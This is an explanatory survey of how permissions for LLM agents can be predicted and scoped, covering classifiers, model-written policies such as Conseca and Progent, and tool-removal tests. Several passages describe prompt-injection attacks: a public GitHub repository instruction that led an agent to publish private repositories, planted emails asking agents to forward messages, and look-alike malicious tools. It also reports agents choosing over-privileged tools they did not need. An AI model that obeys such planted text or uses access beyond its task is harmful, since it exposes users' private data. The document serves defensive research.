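# Predicting the permissions of AI agents, with confidence thresholds

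## Permissions, least privilege and the two errors

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading files, querying databases, sending email or editing code, and carries them out through software tools. Each action requires a permission, the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. Permission prediction is the attempt to work out automatically which permissions an agent should have for its current task. The predictors covered here attach a confidence score to each answer. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system acts on the answer by itself. Otherwise, it refuses the permission, grants a narrower one, or asks a person.

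The goal is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should hold no more power than its job requires. The rule is awkward to apply to an AI agent because the agent's job can change with every sentence the user types.

### How a permission reaches an agent

A grant is a decision that gives an agent one or more permissions, and a credential is what the agent's software presents to use them, such as a password, key or token. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can get this authority. A user can delegate it, so that the agent acts in the user's name, or an organisation can give the agent its own managed identity. Either way, in the common arrangement the paper describes, whoever issues the credential fixes the authority when issuing it, and the model that picks the actions cannot see how much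 authority it has.

For example, GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, publishes a server that lets an agent search code, read bug reports or propose changes. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In the setup that GitHub (2026) documents for the locally run version, the user creates a personal access token (a string of characters that works much like a password) and passes it to the server in a setting. When the model picks a tool, the server calls GitHub with that token. GitHub then checks what the token covers, but this check doesn't take the task into account.

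### Least privilege when the job keeps changing

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage that an attacker or an ordinary bug could cause. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to agents and specifies that an agent given extra rights for an action should lose them as soon as the action ends.

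An agent's job is harder to define than a phone app's, which is more or less fixed. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an Android developer knows what the app is for, picks permissions to match, and shows them to the user at installation; an analyst can later read the code and check whether each permission serves the app's stated function. An agent has no fixed purpose and no fixed code to inspect, so the right permissions have to be inferred from a plain-language request.

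Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, to say that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Clearing the agent's memory and working out its permissions again is safe but loses useful context. Adjusting the permissions in place keeps that context, but the memory already contains text from people who have written on the issue page, some of whom may be hostile. The researchers consider how to make this adjustment securely an open research problem.

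Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, turn this dependence on the task into a formal definition. They study Agent Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. For a Skill $\sigma$, a user's prompt $p$ and an action $a$ that the Skill performs, they define

$$\text{OverPriv}_\sigma(a,p) \;\triangleq\; \text{type}(a)\in\mathcal{T} \;\wedge\; \big(\neg\text{Auth}_p(a) \,\vee\, \text{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p)\big)$$

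Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of action types that matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. $\text{Auth}_p(a)$ holds if the action, including its data source and destination, falls within the authority that the prompt conveys. $\text{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p)$ holds if the agent would still complete the task without the action, with the required side effects intact and the user's goal met. So an action is excessive if the request did not authorise it *or* if the task would have succeeded without it. Both conditions depend on $p$, so the same action can be excessive under one prompt but not another.

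One of their examples is a Skill that analyses code repositories, collects details about the computer it runs on, and sends its report to an outside address. If the user asked for an analysis with machine details and a synchronised report, all of this is appropriate. If the user asked only for a local summary of risky recent changes, collecting the details and sending the report are both excessive, even though the Skill's code is the same.

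Wu, Wang and colleagues then ran their detector on 68,312 Skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, a little under one in ten. These include Skills by careless authors as well as malicious ones. The detector generated the test tasks itself from each Skill's structure, so the figure counts Skills that overreach under some plausible request. It doesn't measure how often they overreach in daily use, which probably depends a lot on what people ask for.

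### One token, forty tools

A credential can allow much more than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through the MCP server, using a "classic" token (GitHub's older type) with the `repo` scope, a named bundle of permissions. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` includes reading and writing code in public and private repositories, and also covers collaborators, invitations, deployment statuses and webhooks (automatic notifications to other services). The scope never allows more than the user could do personally, but that is a weak limit when the user is a working programmer.

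By Parkinson and colleagues' count, this token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Every tool works on any repository the user can access. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The other 38 or so tools are excess, and so is the two tools' access to every other repository.

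People issue such tokens partly because the available permissions are coarse. GitHub's guide *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that scopes cannot limit an outside application to reading source code. The server's documentation gives `repo` as the required scope even for tools that only read, such as the one that lists a project's automated build runs. Someone who correctly predicts that a task needs only read access still has to grant write access if the system has no read-only permission.

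GitHub has a newer, fine-grained type of token that can be narrower. Parkinson and colleagues note that read access to the single repository would have stopped an attack that Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. In that attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for instructions. But the narrow token's permissions suit only one task. The user's next request is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository.

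The server has some controls that help but don't close the gap. Since January 2026, it has checked the scopes of a classic token at startup and hidden the tools the token cannot use (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to reject calls the token doesn't permit. When users sign in through OAuth, a standard for letting one application act on an account held with another, the server requests more scopes as they are needed. This comes closest to matching permissions to the task, though it still grants permissions by scope. A read-only setting removes all the tools that write, but someone has to turn it on before the task is known, and it still allows reading from every repository the token covers.

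Excess permissions can do harm even when nobody attacks, because an agent will sometimes use them without needing to. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six of the agents picked a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough.

### Deciding at installation, or at every use

Older systems ask the user for permissions either once at install time, before the program runs, or at runtime, when the program first tries to access something, such as a map app requesting the phone's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that both approaches suit agents poorly.

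An agent's behaviour depends on the request and on what its tools return, so at installation nobody can list the resources it will need. Install-time permission requires such a list. Without one, the user can only approve everything the agent might conceivably need, which is how agents end up with the `repo` token. A security team that writes the rules by hand has the same problem a little later because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an agent's plan changes as new facts and clarifications come in.

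Runtime prompts are better timed, but an agent can trigger too many of them. They work on phones because an app uses only a few sensitive resources and the user is already tapping through its screens. An agent that books a trip may need a name, a date of birth, a calendar, a payment card and a passport scan within a minute, and the user delegated the booking to avoid dealing with it. Frequent prompts also make users less attentive, and prompts are only useful if users consider them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its prompts.

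Both methods have some use. Wu, Yang and colleagues would keep install-time permission for connecting an agent to an account, where one considered decision is reasonable. Prediction is supposed to take over the many small decisions that come after that connection and before any single action, which are too specific to make in advance and too numerous to put to a person.

### Over-grants and false denials

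A predictor can make two kinds of error: an over-grant, where it gives a permission it should have withheld, and a false denial, where it withholds one it should have given. Two standards are in use for deciding which permissions it should give. Under the task-need standard, it should give those the task requires, and under the user-consent standard, those the user would allow.

The same decision can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Suppose a tax form requires a social security number, but the user would never let an agent have it. Withholding the number is a false denial if the standard is what the task needs, but correct if the standard is what the user would consent to. An error rate therefore means little unless the standard is stated, and two systems with a reported accuracy of 90% may have been measured against different standards.

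A false denial also tends to break something, so the user notices it quickly, while an over-grant breaks nothing and can go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder argued from this in 1975 that systems should refuse access by default. The difference is a problem for a system that learns from its users' complaints, because nearly all the complaints will be about false denials, and each correction will push the system towards granting more.

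False denials are also harmful, because a run of them can easily lead to a very large over-grant. People who cannot get their work done look for a way around the restrictions. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in authority just to make progress, and Zhang and colleagues warn that people decline to adopt burdensome security mechanisms or switch them off.

### Need, consent and the action itself

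The two standards are based on two questions: does the task need this permission, and would the user allow it? A third question concerns a single action rather than a permission: is it acceptable now, given what the agent has read, what it is about to send, and to whom? People who discuss agent permissions often shift between these questions, even though the answers can differ.

People sometimes agree to share data that a task doesn't need and withhold data that it may need. In the permission study by Wu and colleagues, 205 people in the United States decided what a hypothetical assistant could share with various tools. For some requests, the researchers added data that the task did not require. Participants shared this data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't. They also withheld passport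 information 54% of the time, although tasks such as identity checks often depend on it. Participants were responding to written scenarios with no real personal data at stake, and the researchers judged necessity by a list of data they had drawn up for each tool. The exact percentages may not carry over to real use, but the gap between what people share and what a task needs seems unlikely to disappear.

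The third question is separate from the other two because a permission covers many possible actions. An agent with permission to comment on issue 745 could post "done", or it could post a password it had found elsewhere. In both cases the task needs the permission and the user consents to it, and the only difference is the content of the comment.

A single request for a passport number can raise all three questions. Wu and colleagues mention a flight-booking tool that tells the agent to include the passport number for a domestic flight, because the tool is malicious, compromised or has a bug. Suppose the traveller has used the tool for trips abroad and long ago chose to always share passport details with it. The task doesn't need the number, since the flight is domestic. Going by that earlier choice, the user would allow the agent to share it. Neither answer settles whether it is acceptable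 to send the number now. If the tool has a bug and the number goes to an airline that already has it on file, little harm is done. If a thief has taken control of the tool, the agent is about to give them the traveller's passport number.

If the flight were international instead of domestic, the task would need the number, but the traveller's consent and the danger from a hijacked tool would not change. A predictor of task need would withhold the number for the domestic trip and release it for the international one. A predictor that had learned this traveller's habits would release it for both. Neither would detect that the number was going to the wrong address.

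## Predicting what a task needs from its description

When an agent starts a task, the best evidence of what it will need is usually the message the user has just typed. A predictor of task need has to turn that message into a set of permissions. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines the set for a task $t$ as

$$\Pi = \{(s, tx) \mid s \in \tau_{tools}(t),\; tx \in \tau_{trans}(t,s)\}$$

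Here $\tau_{tools}(t)$ gives the tools task $t$ needs, and $\tau_{trans}(t,s)$ gives the operations it needs on tool $s$, such as reading or writing. The agent holds these permissions only while the task lasts. The definition assumes both functions are known, but a predictor has to estimate them from the request's wording.

Researchers predict what a task needs in two main ways. One is to train or prompt a classifier to score each permission on a fixed list. The other is to have a language model write rules for the task, which ordinary software then enforces.

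### A fixed list with a score for each permission

Permission prediction is a multi-label classification problem, in which the program makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. Given a task description $x$ and $K$ permissions, the classifier computes scores $s_1(x), \dots, s_K(x)$, each between 0 and 1. The system grants permission $k$ if $s_k(x) \ge \theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the threshold for that permission. The scores don't have to add up to one, because a task can need several permissions or none.

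Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, released 600 synthetic requests for training and testing such a classifier. Later, Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used them to compare three predictors. The requests come from employees of TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments: Engineering, Data and Analytics, Security, Customer Success, Finance, and Legal and Compliance. There are 15 permissions that an agent might receive:

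| What the agent works with | To look things up | To change, send or run things |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | `github_read` | `code_execute`, `pull_request_create` |
| Jira | `jira_read` | `jira_write` |
| Confluence | `confluence_read` | none |
| Company database | `database_read` | none |
| Salesforce | `salesforce_read` | none |
| Slack | `slack_read` | `slack_write` |
| Email | `email_read` | `email_send_external` |
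| Files in the session | `file_read_uploaded` | `export_file` |
| Web addresses | `http_request` | the same permission |

Confluence holds a company's internal documents, Jira tracks its tasks and bugs, Slack is a chat service, and Salesforce stores customer records. Each permission corresponds to something an administrator can issue, such as a Slack token or a database certificate. Noyan rejected a broader `internal_search` permission because no single credential would provide it. The system sorts the permissions into three risk tiers, with four denied by default, eight granted with some justification, and three allowed by default. Riskier permissions get higher thresholds.

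In one example, an engineer asks for a summary of a Confluence page. The task needs only `confluence_read`, although an Engineering agent may hold twelve other tools.

To build the dataset, a language model first writes requests based on TechCorp's written policy, without seeing the list of permissions. Noyan varied the tone and added typos and situations such as a production incident or an end-of-quarter rush. A separate language model call then marks the minimum permissions each request needs, using the policy and the list. Writing and labeling requests in one step could produce wording that reveals the correct permissions. The label for the Confluence summary is a row of fifteen numbers, with a 1 for `confluence_read` and a 0 for everything else.

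To check the labels, one expert reviewer labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. Most tasks need only two to four permissions, so two labellers who said no to nearly everything would often agree by luck. Noyan therefore reports Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement between the labellers and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa was 0.917 over 688 decisions, which is high. The reviewer then read the model's reasons and went through 20 disagreements, taking the blame for ten, blaming the model for eight and leaving two open. This raised kappa to 0.967, but a reviewer who has just read the model's arguments is no longer an independent check. Even by the corrected labels, the model got the whole set right for only 85% of the 60 requests. If the sample is typical, around 15 in every 100 requests have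 at least one wrong label.

No agent carried out these tasks, either. The labels are careful judgments of what each task should need, so an agent with exactly those permissions might still be unable to finish.

### Word counts, a trained encoder and a prompted model

The simplest of the three predictors uses only the words in the request. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight if it appears often in this request and rarely in the others. Noyan applies it to single words and two-word phrases, up to 10,000 in all, and fits a logistic regression for each permission:

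$$s_k(x) = \sigma\big(w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of word weights. Fitting chooses $w_k$ and $b_k$ so that words typical of requests needing permission $k$ raise its score. The word "Confluence" should make the summary request easy. A colleague who writes "check how we handled this last time" may need the same page, but none of those words points to Confluence.

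RoBERTa-large is a language model with 355 million parameters that turns a passage into numbers representing its words in context. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't write replies. Noyan gave it fifteen outputs, one per permission, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 500 of the requests. The model went through them 40 times, which took about 14 minutes on one modest graphics processor. The training minimised a weighted cross-entropy loss, which for one request is

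$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} \Big[ c_k\, y_k \log s_k(x) + (1-y_k)\log\big(1-s_k(x)\big) \Big]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the task needs permission $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A confident wrong answer costs a lot. The weight $c_k$, capped at 10, makes it more expensive to miss a permission that few tasks need. Without it, the model could do fairly well by denying the rare permissions every time.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, needed no training for this task. Noyan gave it a few-shot prompt, containing all 15 permissions and six hand-picked examples from the training set, and asked it to write a confidence for each permission. For the Confluence request, the logistic regression and RoBERTa compute 15 scores from learned weights, while Haiku writes 15 numbers as text. The correct result for all three models is a score for `confluence_read` above its threshold and scores for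 the other 14 permissions below theirs.

Noyan tested all three on the remaining 100 requests and compared them by macro-F1. For each permission,

$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

where $TP_k$ counts correct grants, $FP_k$ over-grants and $FN_k$ false denials, all by the task-need standard as the labels express it. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the 15 permissions, so a rare permission counts as much as a common one. TF-IDF with logistic regression scored 0.70, RoBERTa 0.881 and Haiku 0.886.

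F1 counts an over-grant and a false denial equally, even if the over-grant exposes the customer database and the false denial only delays a summary. RoBERTa and Haiku had nearly the same F1, but Haiku over-granted on more requests, while RoBERTa more often withheld something the task needed.

Word counts score about 0.18 lower than either language model on the 100 test requests, a gap that probably wouldn't vanish in a bigger test. The test is too small to rank RoBERTa and Haiku, which differ by half a point (about 0.005), a difference Noyan calls negligible. Suppose ten of the 100 requests need a certain permission, and a predictor gets all ten right with no over-grants. If it missed one, F1 for that permission would drop from 1 to 0.947, and macro-F1 would drop by 0.0035. Two such misses would more than cover the difference between RoBERTa and Haiku, and wrong labels in the test set could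 easily account for that many. The small sample also makes percentages imprecise. If a predictor handles 80 of the 100 requests correctly, its true success rate on requests of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

The test was also easier than real use, because the training and test requests came from the same six departments, company policy and generating procedure. RoBERTa may have learned that Finance requests tend to need the database without learning much about what the tasks involve. Noyan acknowledges that the results can't show whether this happened, and suggests training without one department and then testing on it.

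Haiku saw only six examples, so its score is some evidence that memorising departments doesn't fully explain the results. But a language model also wrote the answers Haiku was scored against, and the two may share assumptions about what a task needs. Noyan describes Haiku as a frontier model, but it belongs to Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, so a stronger model might do better. Every request in the dataset is legitimate, so the results don't cover requests that an attacker has altered.

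### Having a language model write the rules

A fixed list has no entry for "send email, but only to colleagues". A language model can write such a rule for the task at hand, specifying which tools the agent may call and with which arguments (the values it supplies to a tool, such as an email's recipient). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 designs that let permissions differ from user to user. Five of them predict the policy from the request or other context, without asking the user for any rules. Another, MiniScope, uses an optimisation program to find the smallest sufficient set of privileges. Of the twelve designs that try to reduce the user's work, five enforce the resulting rules without relying on a model's judgement and two state their rules in a formal language, but none does both.

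*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system for an agent that handles files and email on a Linux computer. Conseca gives a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies, and any context that the developer trusts. In the prototype, this context includes email addresses, file names, the date and the user's name, but not the contents of emails and files, because an attacker could have written them.

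For each tool command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what pattern the arguments must match, and a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then enforces the rules without a model, comparing each command with them and running the command if it fits. If it doesn't fit, the agent gets the reason back and can try something else. Conseca's design calls for one policy per request, although Noyan describes it as generating a policy each time the agent tries an action.

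In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. This is much narrower than general permission to send email, but some of it is guesswork. Alice never said the subject line had to contain "urgent", so the rule would block a reply headed "Re: server down", which is a false denial by the task-need standard. The recipient pattern, as printed, doesn't check where the address ends, so an outside address with "@work.com" in the middle could get through.

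Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 tasks to test Conseca. The agent completed an average of 14 with no policy, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. It completed fewer tasks with Conseca than with no policy because Conseca blocked commands that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent then failed to find another way. The permissions a task needs therefore depend partly on the agent's ability to find alternatives.

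The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in the urgent emails. The test used 20 tasks, one planted email and an older Google model, so it is closer to a demonstration than a measurement, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

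Conseca fixes the policy when the task begins. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, but lets the model propose changes during the task. The first policy allows certain tool calls and blocks all others. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need updating, without seeing the result. If so, it is shown the result and drafts a new policy.

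A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An update can remove permissions without anyone's consent. If it would allow even one new call, a person must approve it or a setting that someone chose in advance must permit it.

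The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, chat and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with only the policy that the model wrote before the agent had read anything, and 1.0% with updates to that policy. Most of the protection therefore came from the first policy. The agent did its tasks about as well with the defence as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successes involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

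These results are good, but they don't show how accurately the model predicted what each task needed. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues had already manually allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, so the model didn't have to predict most of the read access each task needed. An attack benchmark also detects an unneeded permission only if one of its attacks exploits it. Progent's 1.0% and Haiku's 0.886 can't be meaningfully compared because they measure such different things.

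*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSentry, a system for phone agents that gives the policy writer less freedom. It interprets the request and builds the policy from ready-made templates. If the user asks the agent to sign up for an app, the agent may read email from the app's domain for a short time but may not send any. In the researchers' single demonstration, the agent found its verification code and the system blocked a planted instruction to forward private email. Cai and colleagues report no error rates and don't explain what happens to a task that fits none of the templates.

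### "Fix the failing build"

The same request can require different permissions depending on the cause of the problem. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing build", meaning that the automated process for compiling and testing the code has stopped working. If the cause is a typo, the agent needs to read the code, run the tests and propose a correction. If a package is out of date, the agent may also have to download a new one, which requires TechCorp's `http_request` permission. If a test fails because someone reorganised the database, the agent may need `database_read`.

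A classifier that receives only those words has to produce the same scores every time. Its best score for each permission is the fraction of such requests that turn out to need it. If a fifth of failing builds require a look at the database, for example, the ideal score for `database_read` is 0.2. Always denying the permission would then make a fifth of the repairs fail, while always granting it would expose the database unnecessarily in the other four-fifths. In general, if a fraction $p$ of identical requests need a permission, any fixed answer is wrong for at least $\min(p, 1-p)$ of them. A bigger model or more training data can't lower this limit, because the missing fact is in the build log, which nobody has read yet.

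Noyan raises the same problem with a production incident. The agent seems to need only `jira_read` to look at the alert, but following the ticket to the code requires `github_read`, and reproducing the bug requires `code_execute`. Since the classifier runs only once, at the start, the system must either grant too few permissions for the agent to finish the work or grant them generously whenever a request sounds complicated. Noyan argues that the system can still withhold some permissions, because debugging rarely requires posting to Slack. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve harder cases such as database access, a risky permission that debugging sometimes requires.

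The dataset isn't much help in estimating how often this goes wrong. For an open-ended request, the labelling model guessed the diagnosis from the same few words that the classifier receives, so a high score shows only that the classifier's guess matches the labelling model's.

Conseca has the same difficulty, because the model that writes the policy doesn't see the build log. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit and give the example of a user who tells the agent to do the tasks in a manager's email. A developer could make the policy more precise by trusting the log. But build logs often contain text from downloaded packages and outside contributors, and whoever wrote that text could use it to influence the policy.

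Progent is better suited to this kind of task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the language model proposes adding the tools for that, and the solver flags the update as an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, another update restricts messages to that recipient. This update takes effect without approval because it only removes permissions. An agent repairing a build could likewise get access to the log first, and to the database only if the log indicates that the repair needs it.

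The difficulty is then deciding which requests for more access to approve, because a real need and an attacker's instruction can arrive in the same tool result and both lead to such a request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a language model filtering out malicious instructions. The objection appears to concern a version without the solver. The solver now prevents an expansion caused by malicious instructions from taking effect unnoticed, but it can't determine whether an expansion is a good idea. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's warnings blocked none of them. Fewer attacks succeeded when they automatically denied every expansion, but the build would then stay broken whenever the diagnosis called for more access.

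Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, which suggests that approving them would be a small burden. But the share of tasks interrupted could be higher, because one expansion is enough to interrupt a task. AgentDojo also doesn't include software development tasks, where each diagnosis can require unexpected access.

### What `database_read` covers

A predictor can choose the right permission and still give the agent too much access. At TechCorp, `database_read` lets an agent read a data warehouse that includes a copy of the company's Salesforce data. An agent needs this permission whether an employee asks for a count of last week's sign-ups or for the contact details of every customer. Both grants count as correct under F1, but the agent counting sign-ups can also read the contact details. The permission `http_request` is similarly broad, covering calls to the company's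 own servers and to any address on the public internet.

At Noyan's recommended thresholds, `database_read` accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's over-grants and about a third of their risk-weighted total. Noyan concludes that improving the classifier further would help little, and that the next step should be a finer list of permissions, with `database_read` split by how sensitive the data is.

Splitting the permission makes sense as a way to limit damage, but it is less clear that coarse permissions cause the classifier's errors. In this test, an over-grant means the classifier granted database access to a task labeled as needing none. Splitting the permission might make that mistake less harmful, but wouldn't obviously make it rarer. Noyan also attributes most classification failures to permissions that appear too seldom in the dataset, which more examples might fix. Nobody has yet trained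 a classifier on the split permissions to see whether it makes fewer errors.

Someone would also have to judge which data is sensitive. Noyan had the language model mark each request as low, medium or high sensitivity, and the reviewer agreed with only 60% of the marks. Of the 24 disagreements, the reviewer was right in 17 and the model in 6, with one unclear. Noyan now suggests relabelling the requests by whether the data includes personal information, which is a more definite test. Even with good labels, the administrator would need a credential that opens only one part of the database. GitHub's scopes have the same problem.

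Rules written by a language model can be finer without a new list of permissions, because they can restrict a tool's arguments. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence in which a language model chose whole tools before the task began and the system removed the rest. The simpler defence let more attacks through and also reduced the agent's success at its tasks. The researchers attribute this to its having to either block a tool completely or leave it completely open. This is the closest to a direct comparison between picking from a list and writing rules, although the model that picked from the list was only prompted and had no special training.

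How specific a rule can be depends on the tool. If a database tool takes a table name as an argument, a policy can allow only the sign-ups table. Many database tools instead accept a whole query as text. To block access to the customer table, a rule would then have to recognise every way of phrasing a query that reaches it, which is hard to do with the text patterns that Conseca uses. A policy that allows any query instead gives the agent the same access as `database_read`.

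## Finding what a task needs by removing tools

The direct way to check whether a task needs database access is to remove the access, run the agent again and see whether it still finishes the task. Without this test, labelling the access as necessary is only a judgement. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a permission system around the test. The system experiments in a sandbox (an isolated environment that the researchers can reset), sorts tasks into a few roles, and gives each role a short list of tools.

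### Why frequent use doesn't prove need

Granting an agent whatever it used in the past would be simpler, but a new agent has no usage history, and a log only records what an agent did, which may be more than it needed to do.

One of Luo and colleagues' examples is an operations assistant with 47 tools. It often has to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With every tool available, the assistant used a command-line terminal to search the logs in 31% of its runs. A system that granted tools based on how often they were used would grant the terminal, a very powerful tool. When the researchers withheld it, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead and did the task about as well.

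Agents probably use some tools just out of habit. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to stay with low-privilege tools through temporary failures and use more powerful ones only as a last resort. That training would be pointless if agents picked powerful tools only when they needed them.

Counting can also miss a tool that the agent rarely uses but can't replace. Luo and colleagues tried two versions of role mining, an older technique that derives roles from records of past access. Both dropped necessary tools that the agents rarely used and kept risky ones they called often. The agents completed 64.2% of tasks with one version and 67.8% with the other, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool.

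### Necessity as a difference between two success rates

Let $\tau$ be a task, $t$ a tool and $S$ the other tools the agent has. Write $P_\tau(S)$ for the probability that the agent completes the task when the experimenter gives it only the tools in $S$. Luo and colleagues' definition of the tool's counterfactual necessity then comes to

$$\mathcal{N}(t \mid \tau, S) = P_\tau(S \cup \{t\}) - P_\tau(S)$$

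A tool's effect on a task is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it, with everything else unchanged. The idea comes from causal inference. The experimenter decides which tools are available instead of observing which ones the agent uses.

In the bug-report task, the agent succeeded 93% of the time with all its tools, 5% without the tool that reads cloud files, and 8% without the one that creates bug reports. The necessities of these two tools are therefore 0.88 and 0.85. For the terminal, the difference was within the noise.

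The answer depends on $S$, which matters when tools can replace each other. Suppose an agent has to rename a function and has two editing tools, A and B. It succeeds 90% of the time with both or with either one, and 10% of the time with neither. Then

$$\mathcal{N}(A \mid \{B\}) = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0, \qquad \mathcal{N}(B \mid \{A\}) = 0, \qquad \mathcal{N}(A \mid \varnothing) = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

If an agent has two editors and can do the task with either one, neither looks necessary while the other is available. But if a system removed both, the task would fail. The system can avoid this by removing one editor and then testing whether the agent still needs the other, although the order of testing then decides which editor the agent keeps.

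*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem. It checks the instruction files that coding agents read in a software project, where an attacker may have planted a request for extra access. It withholds one requested permission at a time and flags the file if the agent's code still passes the tests. Because it never tries combinations, it can't show which permissions could be removed together. It also checks that each removal reduces the agent's access, because an agent denied permission to read one file can still read it if it has permission to read the whole folder.

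Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and only three of 85 harmless ones, but every test used the same model and the same small renaming task. Its designers warn that a failed run doesn't prove the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have planned badly or run out of time. The same warning applies to the bug-report example, where success fell to 5% without the cloud-file reader. That drop is odd if the terminal could search the logs, and Luo and colleagues don't explain why the terminal couldn't replace the reader.

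Substitutes also exist among the permissions that large companies publish. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) calls a grant minimal if it is sufficient for a task and no other sufficient grant allows only part of the same access. On Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had several minimal grants, depending on the type of authorisation. On Google's services, 3.2% did. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the permission tables, so these figures don't show how often a working agent has to choose between minimal grants.

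The choice between minimal grants can matter a lot. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. A removal test that started from the broader grant would remove nothing, so it would never reach the narrower one. Choosing between substitutes requires an additional measure of risk.

### From 512 runs to a few roles

An agent with 47 tools has $2^{47}$ possible tool sets, or about 140 trillion. PRISM has a budget of 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark. It starts by running every task once with all the tools, and then repeatedly picks the task $\tau$ and tool set $m$ with the highest value of

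$$\mathbb{H}[f(\tau,m)] \cdot \big(1+\eta\, h(m)\big) \cdot \big(1+\kappa(1-|m|/M)\big)$$

$f(\tau,m)$ is PRISM's current predicted probability that the task will succeed with that set. The entropy $\mathbb{H}$ is greatest when this probability is near 50%, so the first factor favours runs whose outcome is hard to predict. The second favours sets with many high-risk tools, counted by $h(m)$, and the third favours sets that contain few of the $M$ tools. The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ control the strength of these two preferences. Small sets matter because the final grants will be small, and tests that remove only one tool reveal little about how small sets perform.

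After each run, PRISM updates its prediction model. The model reads the task's text and the tool set, and its design lets it learn that one tool can make up for another. Training penalises wrong predictions and any prediction that adding tools would reduce success. Assuming that extra tools never reduce success lets the model learn from less data, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, because extra tools sometimes confuse an agent.

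The model has to generalise a lot. One of the benchmarks has 165 tasks, so if the opening runs count towards the 512, as PRISM's algorithm indicates, only about two more runs are left per task.

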